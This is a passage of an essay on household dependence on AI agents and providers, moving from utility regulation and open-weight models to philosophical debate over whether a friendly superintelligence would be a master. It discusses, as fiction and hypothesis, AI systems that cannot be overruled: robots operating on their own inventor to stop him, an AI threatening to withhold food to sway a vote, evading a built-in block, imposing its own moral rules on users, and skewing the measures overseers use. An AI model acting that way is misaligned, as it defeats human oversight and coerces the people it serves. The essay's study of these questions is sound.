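The provider can also close a family's account. In one respect this is a greater power than setting prices, because a family that pays a higher price still gets its groceries. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account, so he lost his email, contacts and phone number. The New York Times reported the following year that the police had cleared him but Google had not restored the account. Google had reasons to be strict about such images. Its mistake did so much damage because he relied on one company for so many services, and it would have done more if a Google agent had also ordered his food and paid his rent.

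A provider can also refuse service because of a dispute that has nothing to do with the customer. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Programmers who had chosen Windsurf to use Claude had to find another way to get it. The family's agent could similarly lose access to their energy supplier if the agent's provider and the supplier had a dispute.

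Changing the terms is a less dramatic and more common use of a provider's power. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat monthly plans to run OpenClaw, a popular third-party agent, and asked them to pay by usage instead. Anthropic gave a fair commercial reason, that the plans were not designed for such heavy use. But it made the decision alone, and people who had organised their work around the old price had to pay more or stop using the agent this way.

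The provider can also steer the family's choices, as it did when the supermarket's commission led it to move their weekly order. OpenAI has already put advertisements in ChatGPT's free version, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*. Watching the family lets the provider use each of its other powers more precisely. If it knows when the house is empty, which medicines the grandmother takes and how often the parents have looked at a rival's website, it can judge what the family will put up with. The provider may never use this knowledge. Whether it still dominates the family is a question about masters in general, whether they are AIs or companies.

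### Services that stopped

Most of the AI services that people lost in 2025 and 2026 stopped for ordinary reasons. Humane, for example, sold a $699 AI assistant that people pinned to their clothes. On 18 February 2025 it announced that it was selling most of its business to the computer maker HP, and ten days later the pins stopped answering questions. Only recent buyers could get refunds.

ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025. On 20 October, a fault in Amazon's cloud business stopped many of its Alexa voice assistants from responding. It also left some owners of Eight Sleep mattresses too hot, or stuck with the bed propped up, because the beds took their instructions from remote computers. In November, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for some hours, so paying for both as a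 precaution would not have kept a family connected to either.

OpenAI's withdrawal of its model GPT-4o is a better test of what customers can do. When the company released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Some people had built their working routines around the old model, and others thought of it as a friend. They protested, and OpenAI gave it back to paying customers within days. On 13 February 2026 it withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. Customers' objections brought the model back while they were widespread and embarrassing for the company, but did not keep it available.

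None of these failures left anybody hungry or cold for long. In 2025 people could still order food and pay bills in other ways, but a household that had handed everything to one agent would have had a harder time.

### When no other way is left

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, thought competition between companies could hide a deeper loss of choice. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he distinguished an ordinary monopoly, in which one brand dominates, from a "radical monopoly", in which one type of product does. Car traffic has shaped Los Angeles so thoroughly that people can hardly get about on foot or by bicycle, and being able to choose between a Ford and a Chevrolet does little to change that. As customers get cars, shops move to the ring road, where people need a car to reach them.

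Illich also tried to work out what drivers gained. In *Energy and Equity* (1974) he estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, parking it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is less than five miles an hour, about the speed of a brisk walk. The estimate understates the benefit of driving because it ignores how much farther away a driver can take a job or visit a friend. But part of that benefit is access to places that cars themselves had put out of reach.

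AI agents could change a household's surroundings in the same way. If most customers use agents, an energy company can change its prices every five minutes, because no person has to read them. A health insurer can ask for forty pages of evidence, because an agent can fill them in within seconds. A doctor's surgery can stop answering its phone. Each of these changes makes it harder to live without an agent, so a couple who never signed up for one, and who lost no skills, may eventually need one to see a doctor. Competition between providers would keep the price down, but the couple would still need an agent.

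So far, businesses have both encouraged and resisted the use of AI agents. Amazon and United Airlines have tried to block some agents, and as long as they do, they have to keep a website that people can use. Illich's worry becomes serious when companies shut down the websites made for people because too few people use them.

### What a utility owes its customers

"Utility" is also a legal term, and it carries duties that Altman did not mention. An American electricity company generally has to serve anyone in its area who asks and pays, without favouring some customers over others. A state commission sets its prices, normally to cover its costs plus a fair return on its investment. The company has to give notice before it cuts somebody off, and many states forbid disconnection in dangerous cold or heat, or when a resident depends on medical equipment. Since 1999, water companies in England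 and Wales have not been allowed to cut off a home for an unpaid bill, though they can sue for the money.

Regulators also plan for suppliers that fail. When nearly thirty British energy suppliers collapsed in 2021 and 2022, the regulator moved most of their customers to other companies, and an administrator kept the largest supplier running. Customers paid for the rescue through their bills but kept their energy supply, whereas Humane's customers got ten days' notice before their service ended.

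Price control would stop the provider from charging the family more because leaving is expensive. If the agent costs $20 a month to run and the regulator allows $5 on top, the family pays $25 whether leaving would cost them $40 or $300. But AI is harder to regulate this way than water. The cost of running a given model falls so quickly that a price set in January could be far too high by December. Legislators also usually imposed the duty to serve on companies that had a local monopoly because a second set of pipes would have been wasteful. Several companies can sell AI agents in the same street, so a government might do better to make switching easy than to set prices.

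The best-known AI laws in force by late 2026 don't oblige a company to serve a household, limit what it charges or restrict when it may close an account. The European Union's AI Act forbids some kinds of manipulation and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026, requires their developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

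European households get more help from older and more general rules. Under a 2019 directive on digital services, a company that makes a service noticeably worse has to warn its customers and let them leave without a penalty. The EU's data protection law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the data they have supplied. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move and bans switching charges from January 2027. It probably covers many AI agents, since they run as cloud services. These rules could bring the 60 hours down, though a file of old invoices can't replace an agent that knows which engineer turns up on time. American households rely mainly on their contracts and general consumer law.

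### Leaving with an open-weight model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Some companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights. Nobody can withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it, so open weights protect users against a withdrawal like GPT-4o's better than a contract does.

People who rely on open-weight models give up some quality. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December by how long ago a closed model had reached the same score. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and a closed model had reached 337 just 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January at four months. The gap varies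 with the kind of work, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one in computer security. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, so the shorter figures may understate the gap.

These gaps don't matter much for running a house. Both kinds of model can handle tasks that would take a skilled person less than eight hours, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and hardly any household errand takes that long. But an older model might put the family at a disadvantage if it had to bargain with a shop's newer one.

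The bigger difficulty is running the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights (Tunguz). Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, and an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Small models can run on a phone, and Mozilla describes East African farmers who use one to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal. But a family that wants the best open model has to rent it from a company with large computers, so it still depends on a provider, though a different one.

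Open weights give a household some protection, because many companies can rent out the same model. Mozilla found that the best open model sold for 60% of the price of the leading closed one. If a rival provider charged $18 a month instead of $30, the most the household's current provider could charge after four years would fall from $80 to $68. The saving is small because the 60 hours needed to move add more to that limit than the rival's price does. Open weights help far more when the last rival closes. Anyone with enough computers could then start a new one, so the provider could not charge $300 for long.

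This protection depends on companies continuing to publish open models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning such models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. It also reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. If the releases stopped, people could keep running the last model indefinitely, but they would struggle to build its successor.

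### When nobody needs the customer's work

Utility law protects households only while governments want to protect them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason they might stop wanting to. It argues that states, markets and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. A government that neglected its schools got fewer engineers and less tax, and an employer who treated people badly lost them to a competitor. If machines do the work, fight the wars and write the songs, that pressure disappears. This could happen without any AI seeking power or any politician planning it. The losses also make each other worse, because people with less money have less say in politics, which makes it harder for them to get money through politics.

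Altman admitted at the same summit that AI is upsetting the balance between labour and capital, and said nobody knows what to do about it (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*).

Mohseni's model makes the argument more exact. Imagine an AI that doesn't care about people at all. They can stay better off than they were before AI only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ

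Here x is the share of all resources people need to live as well as before, 1 − θ is the share of the AI's output that would be lost without their help, and γ is the damage they could do if bargaining failed, as a share of what the AI can produce. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in people's hands. By Mohseni's formula for human welfare, they then need only a tenth of the total, so x is 0.1, but growth alone gives nobody a reason to provide that tenth. If a third of output still depends on people, their leverage is well above 0.1. If only 2% does, and strikes or sabotage could destroy another 3%, their leverage is 0.05, which is too little to secure the share they need.

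If AI remains a tool, Mohseni adds, the other party in this bargain is the people who control it, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. Most owners care at least somewhat, and they live under laws. Votes can count as part of γ, because voters elect legislatures that can tax a company or break it up. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that γ shrinks as AI becomes more capable. A parliament's power to tax doesn't obviously shrink when the company it taxes gets richer, although the company will have more to spend on lawyers and campaigns.

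Oil states offer some evidence about how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which earned about as much per person from its resources. Neither government needed its people's labour, but between 1971 and 2010 Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea was still losing 109 infants per thousand. Eibl and Hertog think rulers in oil states spend on welfare when they fear being overthrown, as Oman's rulers did after a long rebellion and Equatorial Guinea's did not.

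The evidence on democracy is just as mixed. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concluded that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had become a lasting democracy since 1960. Studies disagree about oil's effect on countries that were already democratic, and some find that it made them more stable. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using figures going back to 1800, found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross dispute this, and Ross dates the effect to after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

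Apart from China, most of the countries leading in AI are already democracies, so only the disputed part of this evidence applies to them. Norway already had elections and courts when it became rich from oil, and it kept them. But even an oil state needs soldiers, policemen and clerks, who can refuse an order. A government that used AI for those jobs would need the consent of fewer people than the ruler of any oil state does.

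*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and could forbid it in critical sectors. Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that when wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are human. He therefore expects power to gather in a few people's hands, and thinks it about ten times less likely that everybody loses it while AI does what its makers intend. Kulveit answers that ownership protects owners only as far as the state enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how they spend the money. However, kings lost that power after a civil war and a beheading, so they are a poor example of people losing power without noticing.

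Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also argues that in scenarios like Kulveit's, every effect makes the next one worse and hardly anybody fights back, whereas people who see a threat coming organise, strike and vote, sometimes before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because people can resist and lose, and they have more leverage while employers still need them.

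Davidson's reply offers little comfort to a family like the one in the example. If both parents lost their jobs to AI, a pension fund and half a house would not replace two salaries, so they would live on whatever the government paid them. *Position* recommends taxing the tokens, or units of text, that AI companies sell, and passing the law soon, while governments still have a reason to care. The money could keep the family fed, but the government would then draw much of its income from the same few companies it was supposed to regulate. A minister deciding whether to cap the price of the family's agent would know that the government depended on those companies for revenue.

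## Would a benevolent AI still be a master?

A provider may overcharge a family to make money, and a minister may allow this because the government needs the revenue. Suppose instead that an AI answering to neither grew the food, ran the power stations and heated every home. It would do this well and care about people, but no person or government could overrule it if it refused an order. Philosophers disagree about whether people living under this AI would be free, and about how much it would matter if they weren't.

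### A mild power

The French writer and politician Alexis de Tocqueville described something similar in 1840, near the end of *Democracy in America*. He thought the despotism that democratic nations had to fear would be gentler than the old kind. He pictured a crowd of equal citizens, each absorbed in private pleasures, and above them a government that foresees their needs, supplies them and manages their main affairs. He asked bitterly why it should not also spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

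Tocqueville wrote that such a power would be like a father's if it prepared people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them children. He didn't think elections would solve this. People would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then return to it, and those who no longer managed their own small affairs would choose badly.

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in an American town and offer a free trial. They follow one rule, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Since almost anything can hurt somebody, they stop people from driving, take away sharp tools and install doors that only a humanoid can open. They operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, made sure no human could change the rule, and when he tries to stop them, they operate on him too. The hero, Underhill, assures a humanoid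 that he is very happy and sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

The humanoids interfere constantly, so Berlin could object to them as easily as Pettit could. A kinder machine would let Underhill drive his car. Whether he would then be free depends on what makes someone a master.

### Pettit's definition

In the best-known definition, from Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to the second. Sparrow (2023) quotes this definition in *Friendly AI will still be our master*.

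In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that people interfere with a choice if they remove an option, replace it with a different one, misrepresent it or credibly threaten to do any of these. The household's agent would remove an option if it blocked a shop, replace one if it added a $10 charge for using that shop, and misrepresent one if it falsely told the parents that the shop had closed.

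"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, not capricious or unfair. Interference is arbitrary if those who interfere can choose whether to do so as they please, and nothing forces them to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit later replaced the word with "uncontrolled". A judge who fines a driver doesn't dominate him if the law limits what she can do and he can appeal. Pettit requires that people "can more or less effectively contest the decision" when it doesn't answer to their interests or ideas.

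Dominating a person, as opposed to dominating a single choice, concerns the choices people need for a good life in their society. Pettit's examples include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house and getting material resources. An AI that ran all of material life would have power over people's access to material resources, and probably over the other choices too, since people need food and transport to move house or visit a friend.

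Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to judge whether people have enough protection. They pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test depends on what people have reason to feel rather than what they do feel, since a timid man may fear a neighbour who can't hurt him and a woman may feel safe with a husband who could ruin her. People who adored the AI could therefore still fail the test if its power to interfere gave them good reason to fear it.

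### Kept like pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks that researchers who try to make a superintelligent AI friendly are hoping for this kind of luck. His argument has six steps.

1. A superintelligent AI could defeat human attempts to limit its power.
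2. It could therefore interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted, whatever they thought about it.
3. Making the AI friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it is able to do.
4. Anyone who can interfere at will in other people's choices dominates them, even without ever interfering.
5. People who live under domination are not free.
6. A friendly superintelligence would therefore make people unfree, however well it treated them.

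A dog can have the run of the house only as long as its owner allows it, and Sparrow thinks people living under a superintelligence would be in the same position. He concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people have strong reason to stop the research. He allows that accepting life as pets might sometimes be the right choice, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

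Most of Sparrow's argument rests on its first step, which he takes from writers on superintelligence such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and doesn't defend himself. If people could still overrule the AI, the rest of the argument would not follow.

Sparrow answers three objections. The first is that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

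An AI might also ask people what they wanted and then do it, much as civil servants carry out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but says that power must be "hostage to reason". A government must justify what it does, and citizens must be able to restrain it if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. They could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult them only for as long as it chose to.

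The third objection is that engineers could build an AI that would never want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case strains both the republican idea of freedom and ordinary ideas about free will. But he says such an AI could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would remain subject to its will. They would be free only if it *could not* act against them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine unable to form certain desires would count as an agent. He also fears that making an AI's motives permanent would make any mistake in them permanent too. Sledge made that error when he gave the humanoids a harmless-sounding rule that nobody could change.

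Sparrow also thinks people would fail the eyeball test, because they would have good reason to pander to the AI, as dogs please their owners to get fed. He treats the test partly as a measure of whether people feel dominated, and assumes that they usually judge their relationships accurately. That assumption is risky with an AI that might be very good at putting people at ease. Pettit's version of the test is safer because it doesn't depend on how people feel.

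### Would a good God be a master too?

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, compares AI to a plane to explain why the best possible outcome matters. People board planes, even though some crash, because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home without needing to know the odds. If the best a superintelligence can offer is life as a pet, and that life is bad, people can likewise reject superintelligence without knowing the odds.

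Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God:

1. Freedom is something people should want.
2. If so, they should not want any being to dominate them.
3. God could interfere in people's choices without their having any control over it, and so would dominate them.
4. People should therefore hope that God does not exist.

Luck's argument covers any being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI, whatever the religion and even if the being has never intervened in the world. Sparrow's answers apply to such a being with little change. God's goodness would not remove God's power over people, and they could not overthrow God if they disliked a decision, even if God had consulted them first. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. If a being that can't form certain desires isn't an agent, then a perfectly good God,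 who can't want anything immoral, isn't an agent either, which few believers would accept.

Anyone who would welcome a good God must therefore reject one of the premises. Luck rejects the first and suggests people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while something could still interfere for the right reasons. Luck imagines two futures in which humans grow decadent with an AI's help and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In one, the AI can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. Luck thinks the second is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because children would otherwise lose care and intimacy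 that matter more than freedom from domination.

The comparison won't trouble everyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God, and guessed that many people shared his problem with cosmic authority. Someone with this attitude can accept Luck's argument and still agree with Sparrow.

For people who would welcome God, an AI is obviously riskier, because God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make the AI good and could fail. That risk bears on only one of Pettit's two reasons to worry about someone's power over you, the probability that they will use it. The other reason is that you are under their power at all, which remains true however low the probability is. Luck's comparison with God is useful because it removes the first reason. If God is certain to do right, people can object only to the power itself, and many do not object to it.

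A better reason to treat the cases differently is that some people would build the AI and everybody else would have to live under it, whereas nobody would have appointed God. A woman can be glad that a good God exists and still object if a company creates a ruler for her without asking. She objects to what the builders did, so her objection would stand even if the AI were perfectly good.

Luck's examples also prove less than they seem to. Pettit doesn't object to all interference. By his standard, the police in another of Luck's examples, who stop a father from burning his child with a cigarette, don't dominate him if courts control them. The war on the aliens is a better case, because no human in that story could be trusted with the control. But it supports giving an AI the power to prevent atrocities, not putting the same AI in charge of everyone's food supply. Parents are a poor model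 for permanent rule, since good parents spend about eighteen years preparing their children to live without them. Tocqueville distinguished a father from a mild despot in this way, and Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way that children are.

Luck doesn't deny that a friendly superintelligence would make people less free, but thinks this need not be bad. Luck is not confident that such an AI would be the right kind of ruler, but hopes not to begrudge its existence if it were.

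### Can a machine be unable to interfere?

Sparrow says people would be free only if the AI could not act against them, so it matters what "could not" means. For human beings, Pettit says that a man who thinks it wrong to read his wife's letters still has the power to read them, because he might change his mind. Simpson reports that Pettit accepts an internal check only if it disables a person, as a phobia does. For example, a man terrified of cellars can't reach a fuse box in one even if he decides to.

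An AI could have either kind of limit. Engineers might train it until it never plans to cut off anyone's heating, which would be like giving it a conscience. Or they might add a separate part that blocks every command to close a heating valve, whatever the rest of the system decides. The second AI couldn't cut off the heating even if it tried, so by Pettit's standard it would lack that power as long as the block held. But a superintelligence might get around the block, and whoever installed the block could remove it and gain the power the AI lacked.

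Sparrow's doubt about whether such a machine would be an agent seems weaker. As Luck points out, most people can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and this doesn't make them less able to act.

A built-in limit can also impose standards on people that they don't share. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that won't let its user buy meat because that would break its moral rules. The paper identifies the people who decided how to align the AI as the potential coercers, since they act on the user through it. Whether they coerce him also depends on background conditions, such as whether he can still buy meat without the assistant.

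### Who is the master?

If the people behind an AI can coerce its users, perhaps the machine is never the master. Jaarte quotes Pettit's 1999 claim that a dominating party is always an agent and can't be just "a system or network or whatever". In Hamilton's account, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. They think algorithms could even reduce domination by leaving officials less discretion and removing biases that come from hunger, mood or pride. But they accept that an algorithm might pass on the will of its creators.

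This is plausible for a formula that decides who gets a loan, but much less so for an advanced AI. Pettit now describes an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He doesn't require the system to be conscious or have feelings. An AI that kept a country fed through a drought, a port strike and an outbreak of cattle disease would be an agent by this standard, so it could dominate people. Pettit adds that agents have power only if they know about it, but a superintelligence would almost certainly know that everyone's food passed through its warehouses.

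If the AI were not an agent, the master might be a company or state that could redirect it. If nobody could redirect it, people would depend on a mindless process, much as they depend on rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that the weather dominates people only metaphorically. People who could neither leave such a machine nor change it by objecting would still be trapped, even though they would have no master.

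Some philosophers want a wider idea of domination that covers cases like this. The encyclopedia describes warehouse workers whose workload, hours and even dismissal depend on an algorithm, and who typically cannot contest its decisions. Jaarte argues that a state's dependence on capital can be a form of domination even though no single agent directs the investors who might move their money abroad.

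The philosopher Niko Kolodny would reach the opposite conclusion. As Pettit reports his view, the main evil is being another person's inferior, and only natural persons can be anyone's superior. An AI that no human controlled would then make nobody an inferior, but one that took orders from a single rich man might make everyone else his inferior. This seems right about humiliation, but people may resent being at something's mercy even if it can't look down on them.

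### Is it interference to stop helping?

An AI that ran material life would rarely need force to control people, because it could stop delivering their food. But stopping a favour isn't usually interference, and a neighbour who has brought someone eggs every Sunday for years can stop when she likes.

If the AI threatened to stop a village's deliveries unless the council voted its way, it would be interfering, because Pettit's definition includes credible threats. The councillors could still vote against it, but only if they were prepared to go hungry. A drought that halved the deliveries would not be interference, because interference has to be more or less intentional.

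The case is harder if the AI sets no conditions and simply stops providing food, perhaps because it has decided that the villagers would be healthier if they grew their own vegetables. Interference makes people's options worse, so the answer depends on what we compare those options with. If the villagers still had farms and shops, they would be roughly where they were before the AI came. But if the AI has taken over the fields, the wholesalers and the lorries over thirty years, the villagers have nothing to go back to, and they end up much worse off than if it had never helped. The neighbour with the eggs, by contrast, didn't close the shops. An AI that has replaced every other source of food therefore interferes when it withholds food, even if it never promised to continue.

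Simpson's summary of Pettit supports this reading to some extent. In that summary, a general obstacle, such as a fuel shortage that stops a driver from going anywhere, counts as interference, though Pettit worries more about specific obstacles such as a roadblock. People who need the AI's food are also in a weak position even before it withholds any. Pettit wants the state to provide for people without resources partly because others could otherwise use their need to push them into contracts that put them under domination.

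### An override nobody can use

A government would probably insist on a legal right to overrule an AI this powerful. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this right is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI that at least tries to do its job, so the problem isn't malice. The AI has a limited mandate, which human institutions must renew periodically and can suspend or dissolve.

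Rost compares this AI with a central bank. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. With a superintelligence, every check depends on the overseers being able to judge its work for themselves, so the checks all fail together. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus ended a military crisis within sixteen days in 458 BC and immediately resigned. But Rost points out that a Roman dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow citizens, who could punish him politically if he stayed on.

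Suppose the AI tells parliament that it must close a quarter of the country's farms to save the soil. Parliament has the right to refuse, but its members don't know whether the soil is failing, and every measurement and forecast they can consult comes from the AI. If they refuse and are wrong, people may starve in ten years. So they approve the plan, as they approved the previous two hundred plans. They could also order the AI to shut down, but they may have no other way to feed the country.

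Pettit tests whether people control their government by asking whether those who lose a public decision have good reason to think that it was "just tough luck", and not necessarily the result of a hostile or indifferent will. A farmer who loses her land under an AI's plan might ask a similar question. She may trust the AI, but a parliament that can't check its plans gives her no independent reason to do so.

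Rost also expects the AI's mandate to grow with everyone's consent. Whenever it outperforms a ministry, legislators have a good reason to give it another task. Each vote is democratic, but after enough of them the legislature has little left to decide.

One could object that Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, which would not happen if the tests were rigged. A stronger objection is that people can judge results without following the reasoning. A patient who can't read a scan still knows whether the pain has gone. Rost agrees that this works when experts know only moderately more than other people, but warns that a superintelligence could shape the measures people use to judge it. Parliament could probably tell whether people had enough to eat this winter, but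 not whether the soil would last.

### If welfare or non-interference matters more

Some philosophers think Pettit's standard is so strict that nobody could meet it. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. Pettit doesn't count goodwill as a check on power, so Simpson concludes that the slave is still unfree. But everyone lives among people who could gang up on them. Simpson infers that freedom in Pettit's sense is impossible, and that people can't be free without relying on one another's virtue. If so, depending on an AI's goodwill may be an extreme case of the way people already depend on each other.

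Pettit answers that an agent who can already interfere with you is different from one that might form. Even if this doesn't settle the argument about neighbours, it distinguishes them from the AI, which is already a single agent. Neighbours also need one another, so those who gang up on somebody risk losing help later, a risk the AI wouldn't face.

People who care most about non-interference would judge the AI by how likely it is to interfere. The encyclopedia mentions Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant, who could overpower everyone around him but leaves them alone. If an ordinary government had a one in twenty chance of wrongly blocking a family's choices each year, and the AI had a one in a thousand chance, the family would have more of this kind of freedom under the AI. By the same standard, Williamson's humanoids would be far worse than most governments.

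Others care mainly about how well people live. On this view, a master is bad only as far as he makes people's lives worse, for instance by making them anxious or letting them forget how to look after themselves. Oman's rulers had the unchecked power that Pettit condemns, but they cut child deaths so sharply that few parents would give up that improvement for the right to vote. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Those who value welfare above everything could accept this if the pets lived well.

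Eva Feder Kittay, whose work on caring for her disabled daughter was part of the case for relief, thinks a carer's greater power becomes domination only if the carer abuses it. That fits a mother bathing her daughter much better than Pettit's definition does. But other feminists have replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if domination requires actual or attempted interference, a woman who avoids interference by ingratiating herself with a man would not count as dominated.

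Underhill is in much the same position. He has seen what happens to people who aren't happy, so he tells the humanoid that he is, and an observer who believed him would count him as a success. People's answers are good evidence of their welfare only if they can complain safely, and they can be sure it's safe only if the AI can't punish them. So even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want limits on a kind AI's power. That reason would disappear if people could be certain the AI was kind, but they could hardly become certain by asking those who live under it.

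## Can AI relieve people without trapping them?

A family may want help with its paperwork without being at the mercy of whoever provides it. Regulators, engineers and philosophers have suggested several ways to make this possible. Each addresses a different danger, and most of the evidence comes from older technology because hardly anyone has used an AI agent for long.

### Doing some of the work by hand

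Regular practice helps people keep skills they might need in an emergency or a dispute. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. It had seen "an increase in manual handling errors" and feared that constant automation left pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. It suggested practising when the crew had little else to do. A second alert in 2017 left crews to judge when flying by hand was safe (Werfelman, 2017). The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) went further, encouraging pilots to occasionally hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and perhaps entire flights.

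All three documents give advice but set no minimum. A paper for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, discusses why many pilots are reluctant or unable to practise. It quotes a study in which first officers on the long-haul Airbus A340 generally had more trouble flying by hand than those on the A320, who fly shorter trips and so get more landings. In October 2020 the FAA proposed a survey to learn what airlines had done about the 2017 alert, because it knew of no other source of that information. So there is decent evidence that pilots who practise fly better by hand, but little evidence that advice gets them to practise.

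Pilots may also practise the wrong skills, since the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with the mental side of flying than with the controls. Households should likewise practise judgement, such as noticing a bad tariff or deciding which bill can wait, more than making payments.

The parents could do one month's paperwork a year themselves, with the agent checking each payment before it goes out. By the earlier figures, this would take six hours, worth $120. If it kept them as capable as when they signed up, and the last rival provider closed, it would save them up to $180 a month, or $2,160 a year. It would therefore be worth the $120 a year if they expected to be without a rival provider for more than about one year in eighteen. Nobody knows whether one month a year is enough practice, and we can't tell from the simulations in which people did a fifth of their tasks by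 hand.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, argue that AI systems should also be designed to help people take back control. In their account, a person can recover attention within a session by taking in less and thinking for himself, but rebuilding competence takes sustained practice. People relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, but an emergency may not leave them enough time. They therefore want responsibility to pass to a person only once he has shown that he can do the job. Until then, the people who built and deployed the system should share it. If the agent gave up on the heat pump at two in the morning and woke the father, he would not bear all the blame for what he did next. They have not yet tested this theory.

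### Switching it off on purpose

A fallback protects people from an outage only if it works, and using it is the way to find out. American hospitals run their emergency generators for at least half an hour every month. Around 2011 the film service Netflix began using a program called Chaos Monkey, which shut down its servers at random while engineers were at work. The engineers had to build a service that survived small failures every week, which made it more likely to survive a big one.

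The family could switch off its agent for one weekend a year. They might discover that only the agent can log in to the bank, or that the heating engineer no longer answers the telephone. Either problem would be easier to fix during a planned test in May than during a breakdown in January. A drill before the blackout would also have shown Spain's ambulance services that staff didn't know how to use the old radios.

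A household can easily go a weekend without its AI, but a town that switched off the system running its clinics and food deliveries could hurt people, so it would have to start with one service or one district. Short drills are also a poor test of how people would manage in a long failure, since anyone can put off the laundry for two days.

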